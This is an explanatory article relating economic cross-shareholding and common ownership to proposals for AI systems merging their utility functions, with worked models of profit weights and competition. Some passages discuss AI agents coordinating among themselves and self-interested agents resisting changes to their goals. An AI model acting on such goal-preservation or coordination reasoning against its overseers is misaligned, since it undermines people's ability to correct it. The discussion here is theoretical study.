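# Cross-shareholding and common ownership as partial utility merging between rival agents

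## What is a stake in a rival, and what would it mean to merge utilities?

Cross-shareholding means that competing firms own parts of each other, and common ownership means that the same outside investors own parts of several competitors. Economic theory predicts that both make firms compete less hard, because the people who decide for one firm, or the owners they answer to, gain when the rival does well. Utility merging is a more drastic arrangement, described in writing about artificial intelligence, in which two AI systems with different goals both replace their own goals with a weighted sum of the two. A stake in a rival seems to be a weaker form of this, since its holder also has reason to act on its own payoff plus a fraction of someone else's.

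### Kinds of stake

A stake is a claim on a fixed fraction of another agent's profit, reward or resources. An ordinary company share combines such a claim with a vote, but a passive stake brings income without any say in the other firm's decisions. In 1997, Microsoft bought a passive stake in Apple, acquiring 7% of its nonvoting stock, according to *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2005). Gillette likewise invested in Wilkinson Sword, a rival razor maker, taking 22.9% of its nonvoting shares and 13.6% of its debt.

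Control is the power to decide what a firm does. In the American car rental business, Ford once controlled Hertz and also owned all the preferred nonvoting stock of Budget, while General Motors controlled National and held a passive 25% of Avis. Ford had a financial interest in both Hertz and Budget but no vote at Budget. Control does not require a majority of the shares. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, a guide for antitrust practitioners, note that whether an owner of 49% controls a company depends on whether one person or many people own the other 51%. Ford's stake in Hertz fell from 55% to 49% shortly after it bought into Budget, but Gilo and colleagues still treat Ford as Hertz's controller.

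Cross-shareholding means that rivals hold stakes directly in each other. Gilo and colleagues cite the Japanese and American car industries, the world's airlines and the Dutch financial sector as examples of such holdings among several firms.

Under common ownership, the same investor holds shares in competing firms, even if those firms own no part of each other. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so a fund whose list includes several airlines owns part of each. The three largest managers of such funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, therefore hold shares in many sets of competitors. Airlines became the standard example because the first empirical study of prices under common ownership was about them.

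Competition authorities have focused mostly on full mergers. *Free Entry in a Cournot Market* (2024) notes that non-controlling investments in rivals are common in many industries and countries and have gone largely unregulated. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act exempts stock bought "solely for investment", and courts have interpreted the exemption broadly. The term "common ownership" did not appear in the US Merger Guidelines until 2023.

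Economists describe how these holdings change a firm's incentives with one number, the profit weight λ, which measures how much the firm values a unit of its rival's payoff relative to a unit of its own. At 0 the firm ignores its rival's payoff, and at 1 it behaves as though the two had fully merged. Suppose two agents each sign over to the other a quarter of whatever they earn by their own efforts. Each keeps 75 cents of every dollar it earns and receives 25 cents of every dollar the other earns. A dollar earned by the other is worth one third as much to it as a dollar of its own, so λ is one third.

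### How rivals choose

An agent's utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists usually use profit as a proxy for a firm's utility.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the most utility, taking the others' actions as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each agent, in which each action is a best response to the others. No agent can gain by changing its action alone, though all of them might gain by changing together.

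The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game in which that happens. In one version, two players each hold a coin. Each can keep it or give it up, and if one gives it up, the other receives four coins. Whatever the other does, a player ends up one coin richer by keeping, so both keep and finish with one coin each, when they could have had four each if both had given theirs up. The table shows how the payoffs change if the players first exchange quarter stakes.

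| Choices | Payoffs without stakes | Payoffs after exchanging quarter stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| One keeps, the other gives | 5 for the keeper, 0 for the giver | 3.75 for the keeper, 1.25 for the giver |
| Both keep | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Giving is now better whatever the other player does. If the other player gives, giving yields 4 and keeping 3.75; if the other keeps, giving yields 1.25 and keeping 1. But exchanging stakes doesn't resolve every dilemma. If a coin given up were worth two to the receiver instead of four, both players would still do best to keep after the exchange, although giving would make them jointly richer. Two players who maximised their combined total would give in both versions.

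Firms in a market face a similar problem, which economists study with two basic models. In one, Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that sells more also lowers the price its rivals receive, but it ignores that loss if it has no stake in them. As a result, the firms together produce more and earn less than a monopolist would.

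In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and customers buy from the cheapest. If the products are identical, the costs are equal and each firm could serve the whole market, each has reason to undercut the other until price equals cost and neither makes a profit. In both models the firms would gain from mutual restraint, but their customers would pay higher prices. This is why regulators worry about "cooperation" between firms, even though the word sounds benign in a game about coins.

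### Merging utilities

The AI version of the idea dates at least to Dai (2008), *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Dai started with two corporations that want to work together. They can trade, but then they bear the costs of bargaining, of enforcing contracts and of deals missed because each knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own ends instead of the company's.

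Two AIs face the same choice, Dai argued, but merging should look better to them. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions and hand it all their information and assets. If the first AI's utility is U₁, the second's is U₂ and the agreed weight is w, the new AI maximises

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂.

Agency costs would not persist, because the new AI would have no goals beyond this sum. The two founders would only have to check its design while they built it. AIs able to rewrite themselves could each adopt the combined function instead of building a successor, if someone could verify and enforce the change. Dai thought this might lead a whole society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one.

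A value handshake applies the same proposal to agents that would otherwise fight. *Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which an AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an AI built by aliens wants to turn it into thumbtacks. War would waste resources, might leave the winner weak enough for a third party to attack, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. If both AIs agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could instead rewrite themselves into a jointly designed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander preferred this to a treaty dividing up the universe because the successor could use each resource for the object it suits best, without trade, and would present a united front to outsiders.

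A weighted sum produces the 60–40 mix only for some utility functions. Suppose each AI's utility is the number of its favourite objects, and each lump of matter can make one paperclip or one thumbtack. A paperclip then adds 0.6 to the merged utility and a thumbtack adds 0.4, so the successor makes only paperclips. If each AI values each additional object less than the last, the successor can do better by making both. With logarithmic utilities, the best division of the matter is exactly 60–40.

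Within two months of the original proposal, Dai (2008) described a sharper form of the problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He imagined a paperclip AI and a staple AI, each of which gets one unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its object and nothing otherwise, so they cannot both succeed. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if only slightly, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. It would accept something close to a coin flip between the two goals. But an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin flip between two options to the better of them, so the merged AI they could agree on would not be a standard rational agent.

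A difference in beliefs can have the same effect. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 units, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which each values at 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so separately each would expect 2.7 units from its guess and would try it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect 1.35 units from it and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would therefore prefer to stay separate. So a weighted average of utilities is the simplest form a merger could take, but in some cases only one party, or neither, would agree to it.

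### Why a self-interested agent might prefer a contract

Alexander's paperclip AI does not care who makes the paperclips, so two exact copies of it would have no conflicting goals. But two exact copies of a self-interested agent would compete for the same dollar, because each wants resources for itself.

*Where do selfish values come from?*, a LessWrong post, lists three ways to design a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on what it perceives. Its utility could instead depend on the state of the world, using a function that contains a detailed description of that particular agent. Or the agent could start out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same one.

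An agent that wants wealth for itself has a reason to resist merging. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the general argument with a robot that wants to play chess. The robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, by the agent's current goal, every dollar its future self would willingly spend on the rival is a loss, unless it gets something in return.

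A contract can give an agent a stake in its rival's income without changing the agent's goals. An agent that swaps a quarter of its income for a quarter of its rival's takes an interest in the rival's income because it will receive part of it. If the terms allow, it can later sell the claim or let it lapse, whereas a successor with merged goals would not want to change back. A contract over income may also suit agents whose designs cannot be combined. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that a human can shut down could seemingly not merge with one that lacks this feature. The two could still exchange shares of what they earn.

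The preference for contracts has limits. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* says that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a system defeated in war would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed. A weak AI bargaining with a strong one might be in a similar position.

Selfish agents can also have reasons to change. In the discussion below *Where do selfish values come from?*, one commenter imagines an egoist about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would want that copy to choose the two units, but a copy that is still an egoist will take the one. The original therefore has a reason to become less selfish first. A contract also works only while something makes both sides honour it, which was one of the drawbacks that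 led Dai to favour merging.

### Where the idea comes from

Francis Ysidro Edgeworth wrote down this formula in 1881, in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics*. He was analysing two people who bargain over a contract, and had defined the "contract curve" as the set of settlements from which neither can gain without the other losing. The footnote drops the assumption that both are purely selfish. If X's own utility is P and Y's is π, then X might maximise P + λπ, where λ is "a coefficient of effective sympathy", and Y might maximise π + μP, where μ is Y's coefficient. As the two coefficients grow, the contract curve shrinks towards the utilitarian point, where the pair's total utility is greatest.

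Edgeworth saw such sympathy in domestic contracts and thought it might one day extend to political ones. Economists later applied the same λ to shareholders. Money and Banking's *Common Ownership*, a commentary on diversified funds, opens by quoting the footnote.

A century after Edgeworth, economists described how λ could rise above zero without sympathy. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *The Competitive Stock Market as Cartel Maker*, considered two investors who each own one of two competing firms. As Ederer and Tecu summarise the argument, the investors might buy shares in each other's firms, which would weaken the incentive to compete and let them collect monopoly profits. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, reached a similar result for shareholders who simply want to reduce risk and so spread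 their money across many firms, including competitors. If they all diversify fully and firms serve their owners' interests, the outcome can be a monopoly over an industry or even a whole economy, though nobody intended one. Regulators paid little attention at the time, largely because common ownership was still low.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge suggests that AIs might merge instead of trading, and compares the weights in their joint utility function to equity. Some participants would have a larger stake in the merged mind's values than others.

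An agent that has exchanged quarter stakes with a rival and an agent with a sympathy coefficient of one third both rank outcomes by their own payoff plus a third of the other's, and they make the same choices in the coin game. But Edgeworth's sympathetic contractor cares how the other person fares, while the stakeholder cares about income. Two rivals at λ = 1/3 also still have different objectives, whereas a full merger would give them a single one. It is therefore unclear whether a stake in a rival partially merges utilities or only produces the same behaviour under favourable conditions.

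## How does a stake become a weight on the rival's payoff?

An agent's profit weight is what it receives from an extra dollar of its rival's earnings, divided by what it receives from an extra dollar of its own. Dividing doesn't change the agent's choices, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

The arithmetic is harder for company shares than it was for the two players with coins. A 25% stake doesn't always produce the same λ, because the rival's profit may include income from the firm that holds the shares, and a firm's owners may disagree about what it should maximise.

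### Exchanging fractions of a reward

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who study cooperation between artificial agents, analyse a contract they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its future rewards and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, the first ends up with

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the two agents earn in the game itself. Dividing by s gives r₁ + ((1 − s)/s) × r₂, so

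λ = (1 − s)/s.

An agent that keeps three quarters of its reward has a λ of 0.25/0.75, or one third. At s = 1/2, λ reaches 1 and each agent receives half of the joint total, so both want to maximize that total. If they hand over more than half, λ rises above 1 and each agent cares more about the other's reward than about its own.

When two agents exchange equal fractions of their rewards, the weight λ that each puts on the other's reward exceeds the fraction exchanged, because each also keeps less of its own reward. If only one agent gives up a quarter of its reward, the recipient has a λ of 1/4, since it keeps all of its own reward, and the giver has a λ of 0. If both give up a quarter, each receives 25 cents of every dollar the other earns and keeps 75 cents of every dollar it earns itself, so each has a λ of 25/75, or 1/3.

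In the prisoner's dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore worth 3λ to a player who puts weight λ on the other's payoff, and defecting is worth 1. The two are equal at λ = 1/3, which is the weight players have when they exchange a quarter of their payoffs, so they must exchange more than a quarter for cooperation to be better. A smaller weight was enough in the coin game, where a coin given up was worth four to the other player and λ only had to exceed 1/4.

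The contract requires a common currency that all the agents value equally, and some way to make the agreement binding. It covers losses as well as gains, and it leaves the total reward unchanged, unlike the common machine learning technique of adding an extra term to an agent's reward. A designer who credited each agent with a third of the other's reward would produce the same λ of one third, but the two agents' payoffs would add up to four thirds of what they had earned. Willis and colleagues object that with such methods the source of the extra reward is often unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt them.

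Even among contracts, the stated percentage can differ from the share of its reward an agent actually gives up. Willis and colleagues compare their contract with an earlier model in which everyone pays part of their reward into a common fund, which is then divided equally among them. If two agents each pay in half of their reward, each gets half of its own contribution back and so keeps three quarters of its reward, just as if they had exchanged a quarter.

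### Owning shares in each other

Something similar happens when two firms own shares in each other. A share is a claim on the rival's total profit, which includes whatever the rival earns from its own shareholdings. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two firms' operating profits, V₁ and V₂ their total profits, and a the fraction that each owns of the other. Then

V₁ = π₁ + aV₂ and V₂ = π₂ + aV₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = π₁ + aπ₂ + a²V₁, and therefore

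V₁ = (π₁ + aπ₂)/(1 − a²).

The denominator is constant, so a firm that maximises V₁ makes the same choices as one that maximises π₁ + aπ₂, and its λ is a. Mutual stakes of 25% give a λ of 1/4, compared with 1/3 under reward exchange.

Gilo and colleagues give a numerical example of this case, in which two firms hold 25% of each other and each firm's controlling shareholder holds the remaining 75%. If the first firm earns 100 and the second earns nothing, the second has a claim on 25 of the 100, the first has a claim on a quarter of that 25, and so on in shrinking amounts. The first firm's total profit comes to 106.67 and the second's to 26.67. These add up to 133.33, more than the 100 earned, because some of the same money is counted in both firms' accounts. The controlling shareholders receive 75% of their firms' profits, which is 80 for the first and 20 for the second.

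When each firm holds a fraction a of the other, each firm's outside owners keep 1/(1 + a) of its operating profit and the other firm's outside owners receive the rest. Mutual stakes of 25% therefore divide operating profit between the two groups of owners exactly as a reward exchange of 20% would.

| Each firm's stake in the other | λ | Equivalent exchange of operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 9.1% |
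| 25% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 33.3% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 33.3% |

Two firms must therefore swap a third of their shares to get the same λ as in the quarter exchange. If one firm earns 100 and the other earns nothing, their total profits are 112.5 and 37.5, and the outside owners, who hold two thirds of each firm, receive 75 and 25. The percentages differ because under reward exchange an agent gives up a quarter of only what it earns by its own efforts, and none of it comes back. A firm that swaps a third of its shares pays out a third of everything it receives, but some of that returns through its stake in the other firm.

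For the same reason, a firm doesn't raise its own λ by letting a rival buy its shares. The buyer receives the same fraction of the firm's operating profit as of its income from the rival, so the ratio between them stays the same. Reward exchange does change the ratio, because an agent gives away part of only its own earnings.

With more than two firms, the holdings form a matrix A, a square table in which the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of firm j that firm i owns. The equations become V = π + AV, and the solution is

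V = (I − A)⁻¹π,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. A contains the direct stakes, A² the stakes held through one other firm, and A³ those held through two. To get the weight that firm i puts on firm j's operating profit, divide the entry of the inverse in row i and column j by the entry in row i and column i.

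Indirect stakes can change λ considerably. If three firms each hold 25% of both the others, λ is one third instead of one quarter, since each firm also has a claim on its first rival through its second. A firm can even have a positive weight on a rival whose shares it doesn't own, and its incentives may shift when two rivals trade shares with each other, even though its own portfolio stays the same. But Gilo and colleagues prove that as long as outside investors own part of every firm, a firm's claim on a rival's operating profit is always smaller than its claim on its own. Cross-shareholding alone therefore can't push λ to 1, as an exchange of half of all rewards would.

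### Owners with stakes in both firms

Under common ownership the firms own no shares in each other, so any weight on the rival's payoff must come from the shareholders. In the simplest case, one shareholder makes all of a firm's decisions and cares only about personal income. The weight λ is then that shareholder's stake in the rival divided by their stake in the firm they control.

Telecom Italia, for example, held 56% of Telecom Italia Mobile, a Brazilian mobile operator. Brazil's competition authorities allowed Telecom Italia to raise its stake in Telecom Brazil, which was about to enter the same market, from 19% to 37.3%, on condition that it stayed passive in that company's mobile and long-distance services. By this arithmetic, the larger stake raised its λ from 0.34 to 0.67. A controller can also raise λ by selling shares in its own firm. Without buying more shares in Budget, Ford increased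 its weight on Budget's profit by about 12% when it cut its stake in Hertz from 55% to 49%.

Most large companies have many owners, and those owners hold different portfolios. The standard formula for this case comes from Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*. Let βᵢₖ be owner k's ownership share in firm i, meaning the fraction of the firm's profit that goes to that owner. Let γᵢₖ be the owner's control share, meaning how much the firm's managers count a dollar in that owner's pocket. Then

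λᵢⱼ = Σₖ γᵢₖβⱼₖ / Σₖ γᵢₖβᵢₖ,

where Σₖ means adding up over all the owners of firm i.

*The Common Ownership Hypothesis* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2019) derives the formula by assuming that managers maximise a weighted sum of their owners' portfolio values. A dollar earned by firm i adds βᵢₖ to owner k's portfolio, and firm i's managers weight that gain by γᵢₖ. The sum of these weighted gains over all owners is the denominator. A dollar earned by firm j adds βⱼₖ to owner k's portfolio, and these gains, weighted by the same γᵢₖ and summed over all owners, give the numerator.

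Suppose two competing firms each have a founder who owns 60% of that firm and none of the other, and one fund owns 40% of both. Most studies assume proportional control, under which an owner's control share equals its ownership share. The numerator is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because the founder gains nothing from the rival's profit. The denominator is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so λ is about 0.31, close to its value in the quarter exchange. But the holdings alone don't determine λ, as the table shows.

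| Founder's control share | Fund's control share | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula covers any firm in the owners' portfolios, including firms that don't compete with firm i. O'Brien (2019) points out in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that the institutions that own airlines also own aircraft makers and the companies whose employees fly on business. Higher fares hurt both groups, so the weights on their payoffs give an airline a reason to charge less. The early studies of airlines and banks left such firms out when they built these weights into a modified index of market concentration.

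### The dispute over control

Proportional control gives strange results when most of a firm's owners hold tiny stakes. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two firms, and 900 small investors each own 0.1% of one firm and none of the other. For the firm with the small investors, the fund contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to both the numerator and the denominator. The small investors add 900 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0009 to the denominator, so λ is about 0.92. As the small investors become more numerous and their holdings shrink, λ approaches 1, and the firm behaves as if it had merged with its rival.

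The small investors together have 90% of the control, but they barely affect λ because the formula multiplies each owner's control by that owner's own gain, and each of them gains only a tenth of a cent when the firm earns a dollar. If they acted as a single owner with 90%, the denominator would be 0.81 + 0.01 and λ would fall to about 0.012.

Unequal holdings can also push λ above 1. In an example from Backus and colleagues, ten investors each own 1% of one firm and 3% of another, and tiny investors own the rest. The first firm then values a dollar of the second's profit at three dollars of its own. If the two were equally efficient, the first should set its price so high that all its customers buy from the other firm. Backus and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a real market, though they note that controlling owners sometimes shift assets from companies where they have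 a small financial interest to companies where they have a large one.

O'Brien, who helped devise the formula, is among the critics of how others have used it. He knows of no empirical basis for proportional control. Rotemberg had assumed it in 1984, but O'Brien writes that he and Salop did not know of that paper and chose the assumption only as a convenient way to let control rise from zero to one as ownership did. They also considered other control scenarios, and their predictions depended heavily on which one applied. Under proportional control, a fund with 1% of every firm in an industry would turn the industry into a monopoly if all the other owners were small enough. O'Brien thinks something would prevent this, because small shareholders can vote as a bloc, and an outsider could buy a large block of shares in one firm, press its managers to cut prices, and profit from the business that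 firm took from its rivals. He adds that directors have a legal duty to the firm they direct.

Defenders of the assumption point to the rule of one share, one vote, which most American public companies follow. Small investors also often don't vote. Backus and colleagues cite a review of 3,379 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2017. Institutions owned 70% of the shares and voted 91% of them, while individual investors voted 29% of theirs, so institutions cast about 88% of the votes.

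Giving every owner equal control regardless of stake would be worse. Backus and colleagues imagine a person who owns all of one firm and buys a single share in a rival whose only other large owners are two institutions with 20% each. With equal control, the rival's λ would jump from 0 to 2.5. To avoid such jumps, an owner's control must shrink towards zero as its stake does. Proportional control meets this condition, but so do many other rules.

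Ederer and Tecu add that the growth of common ownership doesn't depend much on the choice of control weights. Under proportional control, the average λ between companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, and it also rose substantially under other control weights. This supports the trend but doesn't establish λ for any particular firm. A founder with 60% can win every ordinary vote against a fund with 40%, so the true λ there might be zero instead of 0.31. Proportional control may also overstate λ when the other owners are tiny, because it treats a fund with 10% of the votes as though it ran the firm. Backus and colleagues say they know of no rigorous model of corporate voting from which the control shares could be derived.

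### The same algebra for people who care about each other

The equations for cross-shareholding also describe mutual altruism. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, considered people whose utility depends on their own consumption and on the utilities of others. In the simplest version, two people get x₁ and x₂ from their own consumption, and each adds a fraction a of the other's utility:

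U₁ = x₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = x₂ + aU₁.

These are the same equations as for the two firms, with different letters, so the solution is again (I − A)⁻¹ applied to the list of x's. The first person maximizes x₁ + ax₂, and the second maximizes x₂ + ax₁. The first person's pleasure pleases the second, which pleases the first again. Edgeworth's formula had no such loop, because his sympathetic contractor cared only about the other's selfish utility. With two people, the loop multiplies the weights on both x's by the same factor, so λ doesn't change. With three people who each put a weight of one quarter on each of the others' utilities, λ rises to one third, as it did for the three firms.

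Bergstrom asked when such a system assigns each person a unique utility for every allocation of goods. He used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which each diagonal entry outweighs the other entries in its row or column, after a change of units if necessary. For two people who wish each other well, this means that the product of their two weights must be less than 1. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, show what can go wrong otherwise. If both weights are 2, the solution is

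U₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3,

so two people who enjoy their own consumption and love each other would apparently both be happier with less of everything. The formula has a solution, but the feedback behind it explodes. If x₁ falls by 1, the first person's utility falls by 1, the second's by 2 and the first's by a further 4, without end.

Shareholdings can't cause this explosion as long as outsiders own part of every firm, because the stakes that rivals hold in any one firm then add up to less than 100%. No such accounting rule limits how much people care about each other, so theorists have to assume a limit.

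Within that limit, the two cases share the matrix, the chain of indirect effects and the resulting λ. In the coin game, two altruists who each put a weight of one third on the other's utility would make the same choices as two agents that had exchanged a quarter of their rewards, or two firms that had swapped a third of their shares. But the payoffs differ. Suppose the weights are one quarter and only the first person consumes anything, 100 units. The utilities are then 106.67 and 26.67, which match the two firms' total profits. The firms' outside owners receive 80 and 20, which add up to the 100 that came in. The first altruist, by contrast, keeps all 100 units to consume, while the second is pleased but has nothing to spend.

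Rival firms also affect one another directly, unlike the people in Bergstrom's model, where each person's x is their own consumption and other people matter only through their utilities. Ray and Vohra prove that if all influence runs through utilities in this way, and the system is continuous and has a unique, stable solution, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The prisoner's dilemma can't meet these conditions, because each player's payoff depends directly on what the other player does. Rival firms can't meet them either, because a price cut takes customers from a competitor whatever stakes the two hold in each other. Even firms with a positive λ can therefore end up in an equilibrium when another outcome would be better for both.

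## How much less do rivals with stakes compete, in theory?

Two competing firms together earn less profit than they would if they merged. If each gives the other's profit one third as much weight as its own, they recover 64% of the shortfall in one textbook model, 44% in another and none in a third. The models differ in whether the firms choose output or price, and in how readily customers switch between them.

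### When firms choose quantities

In Cournot competition, even small stakes reduce output and raise the firms' combined profit. *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* (Reynolds and Snapp, 1986) showed this for identical firms selling the same product. Bresnahan and Salop did related work on joint ventures the same year.

Suppose two firms have the same constant cost per unit, and the price exceeds that cost by 120 − Q, where Q is their total output. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm maximises

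(120 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ + λq₂).

One more unit earns the firm the margin, 120 − q₁ − q₂, but lowers the price of every unit by 1. The firm bears that loss in full on its own q₁ units and counts a fraction λ of it on its rival's q₂ units. It therefore raises output until the margin falls to q₁ + λq₂. When both firms do this, each produces 120/(3 + λ).

| λ | Output of each firm | Price minus cost | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
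|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 1/3 | 36 | 48 | 1,728 | 2,592 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A full merger would raise each firm's profit by 200, and exchanging quarter stakes raises it by 128, or 64% as much. The exchange also lowers consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay) by 608, more than twice the two firms' combined gain.

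A weight of one third gives the firms almost two thirds of the possible gain in joint profit because the first cuts in output raise that profit the most. Joint profit is Q × (120 − Q), which falls short of its maximum by the square of the difference between Q and 60. The quarter exchange lowers total output from 80 to 72, which leaves 60% of the original difference but only 36% of the original shortfall. Two firms that own 25% of each other's shares, with a λ of one quarter, would capture 52% of the gain.

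For a given weight on rivals' profits, competition falls by a larger proportion when there are more firms. *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) analyses n equal firms that each put weight λ on every other firm, and uses a measure of concentration that equals (1 + λ(n − 1))/n. The inverse of this measure can be read as an effective number of competitors. At λ = 1/3, two firms produce as much as 1.5 independent firms would, and ten firms produce only as much as 2.5. No number of firms with this weight would compete harder than three independent ones. But for ten agents to reach a weight of one third on each of the others, each would have to give three quarters of its rewards to the other nine. Common owners can reach that weight more easily, since one investor can hold shares in all ten firms.

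Vives and Vravosinos also let firms decide whether to enter the market. A firm that already has ownership links with the others counts part of the business it would take from them as its own loss, so it may stay out. But softer competition also makes entry more profitable. They find that the first effect tends to outweigh the second when only a few firms are active or overlapping ownership is already high. If the links form only after firms have entered, they tend to attract entrants. The model in the table holds the number of firms fixed, so it can understate the harm to consumers when the links deter entry and overstate it when they attract entry.

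### When firms choose prices

Under Bertrand competition with identical products, a weight of one third changes nothing. Suppose both firms charge the same price above cost and together earn M, half each. This is worth (1 + λ)M/2 to a firm that puts weight λ on its rival's profit, or two thirds of M when λ = 1/3. The firm could instead cut its price by a cent, take the whole market, and earn almost all of M itself. M is larger than (1 + λ)M/2 for every λ below 1, so undercutting is profitable, and the price falls to cost just as it would without stakes. Flath proved in 1991 that the price stays at cost whatever partial stakes the two firms hold, according to de Haas and Paha's *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion* (2021).

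At λ = 1 it makes no difference to the firm whether it or a rival makes the sale, and every price from cost up to the monopoly price can be an equilibrium. Bayona, López and Manganelli (2021), in *Common Ownership, Corporate Control and Price Competition*, find such profitable equilibria when a manager weights her own firm's profit and the average profit of all the other firms equally.

The jump disappears if the products differ. Let m₁ and m₂ be the amounts by which the two firms' prices exceed cost, and suppose the first firm sells

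½ × [120 − m₁ + k(m₂ − m₁)]

units, with the second firm's sales given by the same formula with m₁ and m₂ swapped. The number k measures how readily customers switch to the cheaper product. At k = 0 each firm has a monopoly over its own customers, and as k grows the products become closer to identical. Each firm's best margin, given its rival's, leads both to

m = 120/(2 + k(1 − λ)).

Total sales at equal prices are the same as in the quantity example, so the margins can be set side by side.

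| λ | Quantities | Prices, k = 1 | Prices, k = 100 | Prices, identical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 48 | 45 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 to 60 |

With k = 1, prices rise smoothly with λ. Each firm earns 1,600 without stakes, 1,687.5 if they exchange quarter stakes and 1,800 if they merge, so the exchange captures 44% of the gain from merging. With k = 100 it captures about 2%, and most of the price rise comes when λ is close to 1. A partial weight therefore has a roughly proportionate effect only if a small price cut wins a small amount of business. The prediction for nearly identical products also assumes that firms start a price war over a tiny gain, which people in a laboratory may not do.

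A one-sided stake also works differently under quantity and price competition. Suppose one firm acquires a claim on a quarter of its rival's profit and gives up nothing from its own business, so that its λ is 1/4 and the rival's is 0. If they choose quantities, the holder cuts its output from 40 to 32.7 and the rival expands to 43.6, partly offsetting the cut. The holder's operating profit falls from 1,600 to 1,428, while the rival's rises to 1,904. If they choose prices and k = 1, the holder raises its margin from 40 to 42.7 and the rival responds by raising its own to 40.7. Both operating profits rise, to 1,607 for the holder and 1,655 for the rival. De Haas and Paha prove more generally that a one-sided stake always lowers the holder's operating profit in a quantity game, but can raise it in a price game with differentiated products, provided the two firms' stakes are not too unequal.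 Whether a firm would want the stake depends on what it has to pay for the shares.

A partial stake can also have a large effect when firms' costs differ, even if their products are identical. Shelegia and Spiegel (2012), in *Bertrand competition when firms hold passive ownership stakes in one another*, consider an efficient firm and a rival with higher costs. Without stakes, the efficient firm serves the whole market at a price equal to the rival's cost. Suppose the rival's cost is 40 per unit higher than the efficient firm's, total demand is the same as before, and the rival has a λ of one third. The efficient firm can now charge its monopoly price, 60 above its own cost. It sells 60 units and earns 3,600, which the rival values at 1,200. If the rival undercut, it would sell the same 60 units at a margin of 20 and also get 1,200, so it has nothing to gain by competing.

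Any price from 40 to 60 is also an equilibrium, so the stake allows a higher price but doesn't guarantee one. With a cost gap of 20, the range would be 20 to 30. The price can rise only if the less efficient firm holds a stake. If only the efficient firm holds shares in its rival, the price stays at the rival's cost.

All these models take the products as given. *Characteristics Design* (Miyashita, 2026) lets firms choose the features of their products along with their output. Firms under common ownership can then also avoid hurting each other by making their products less alike. In a simplified version with identical firms, more common ownership leads them to produce more, and consumers and firms together are usually better off. The result depends on firms being able to redesign their products, which in the model costs nothing and happens at the same time as the output decision. This result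 is a reason for caution in applying the first table to industries where products change quickly.

### When the same firms meet repeatedly

Firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with their own. Economists call this tacit collusion. In the standard model, both firms keep to the monopoly outcome until one cheats, and then both play the equilibrium of the one-shot game forever. A firm that cheats therefore earns more now but less in every later period.

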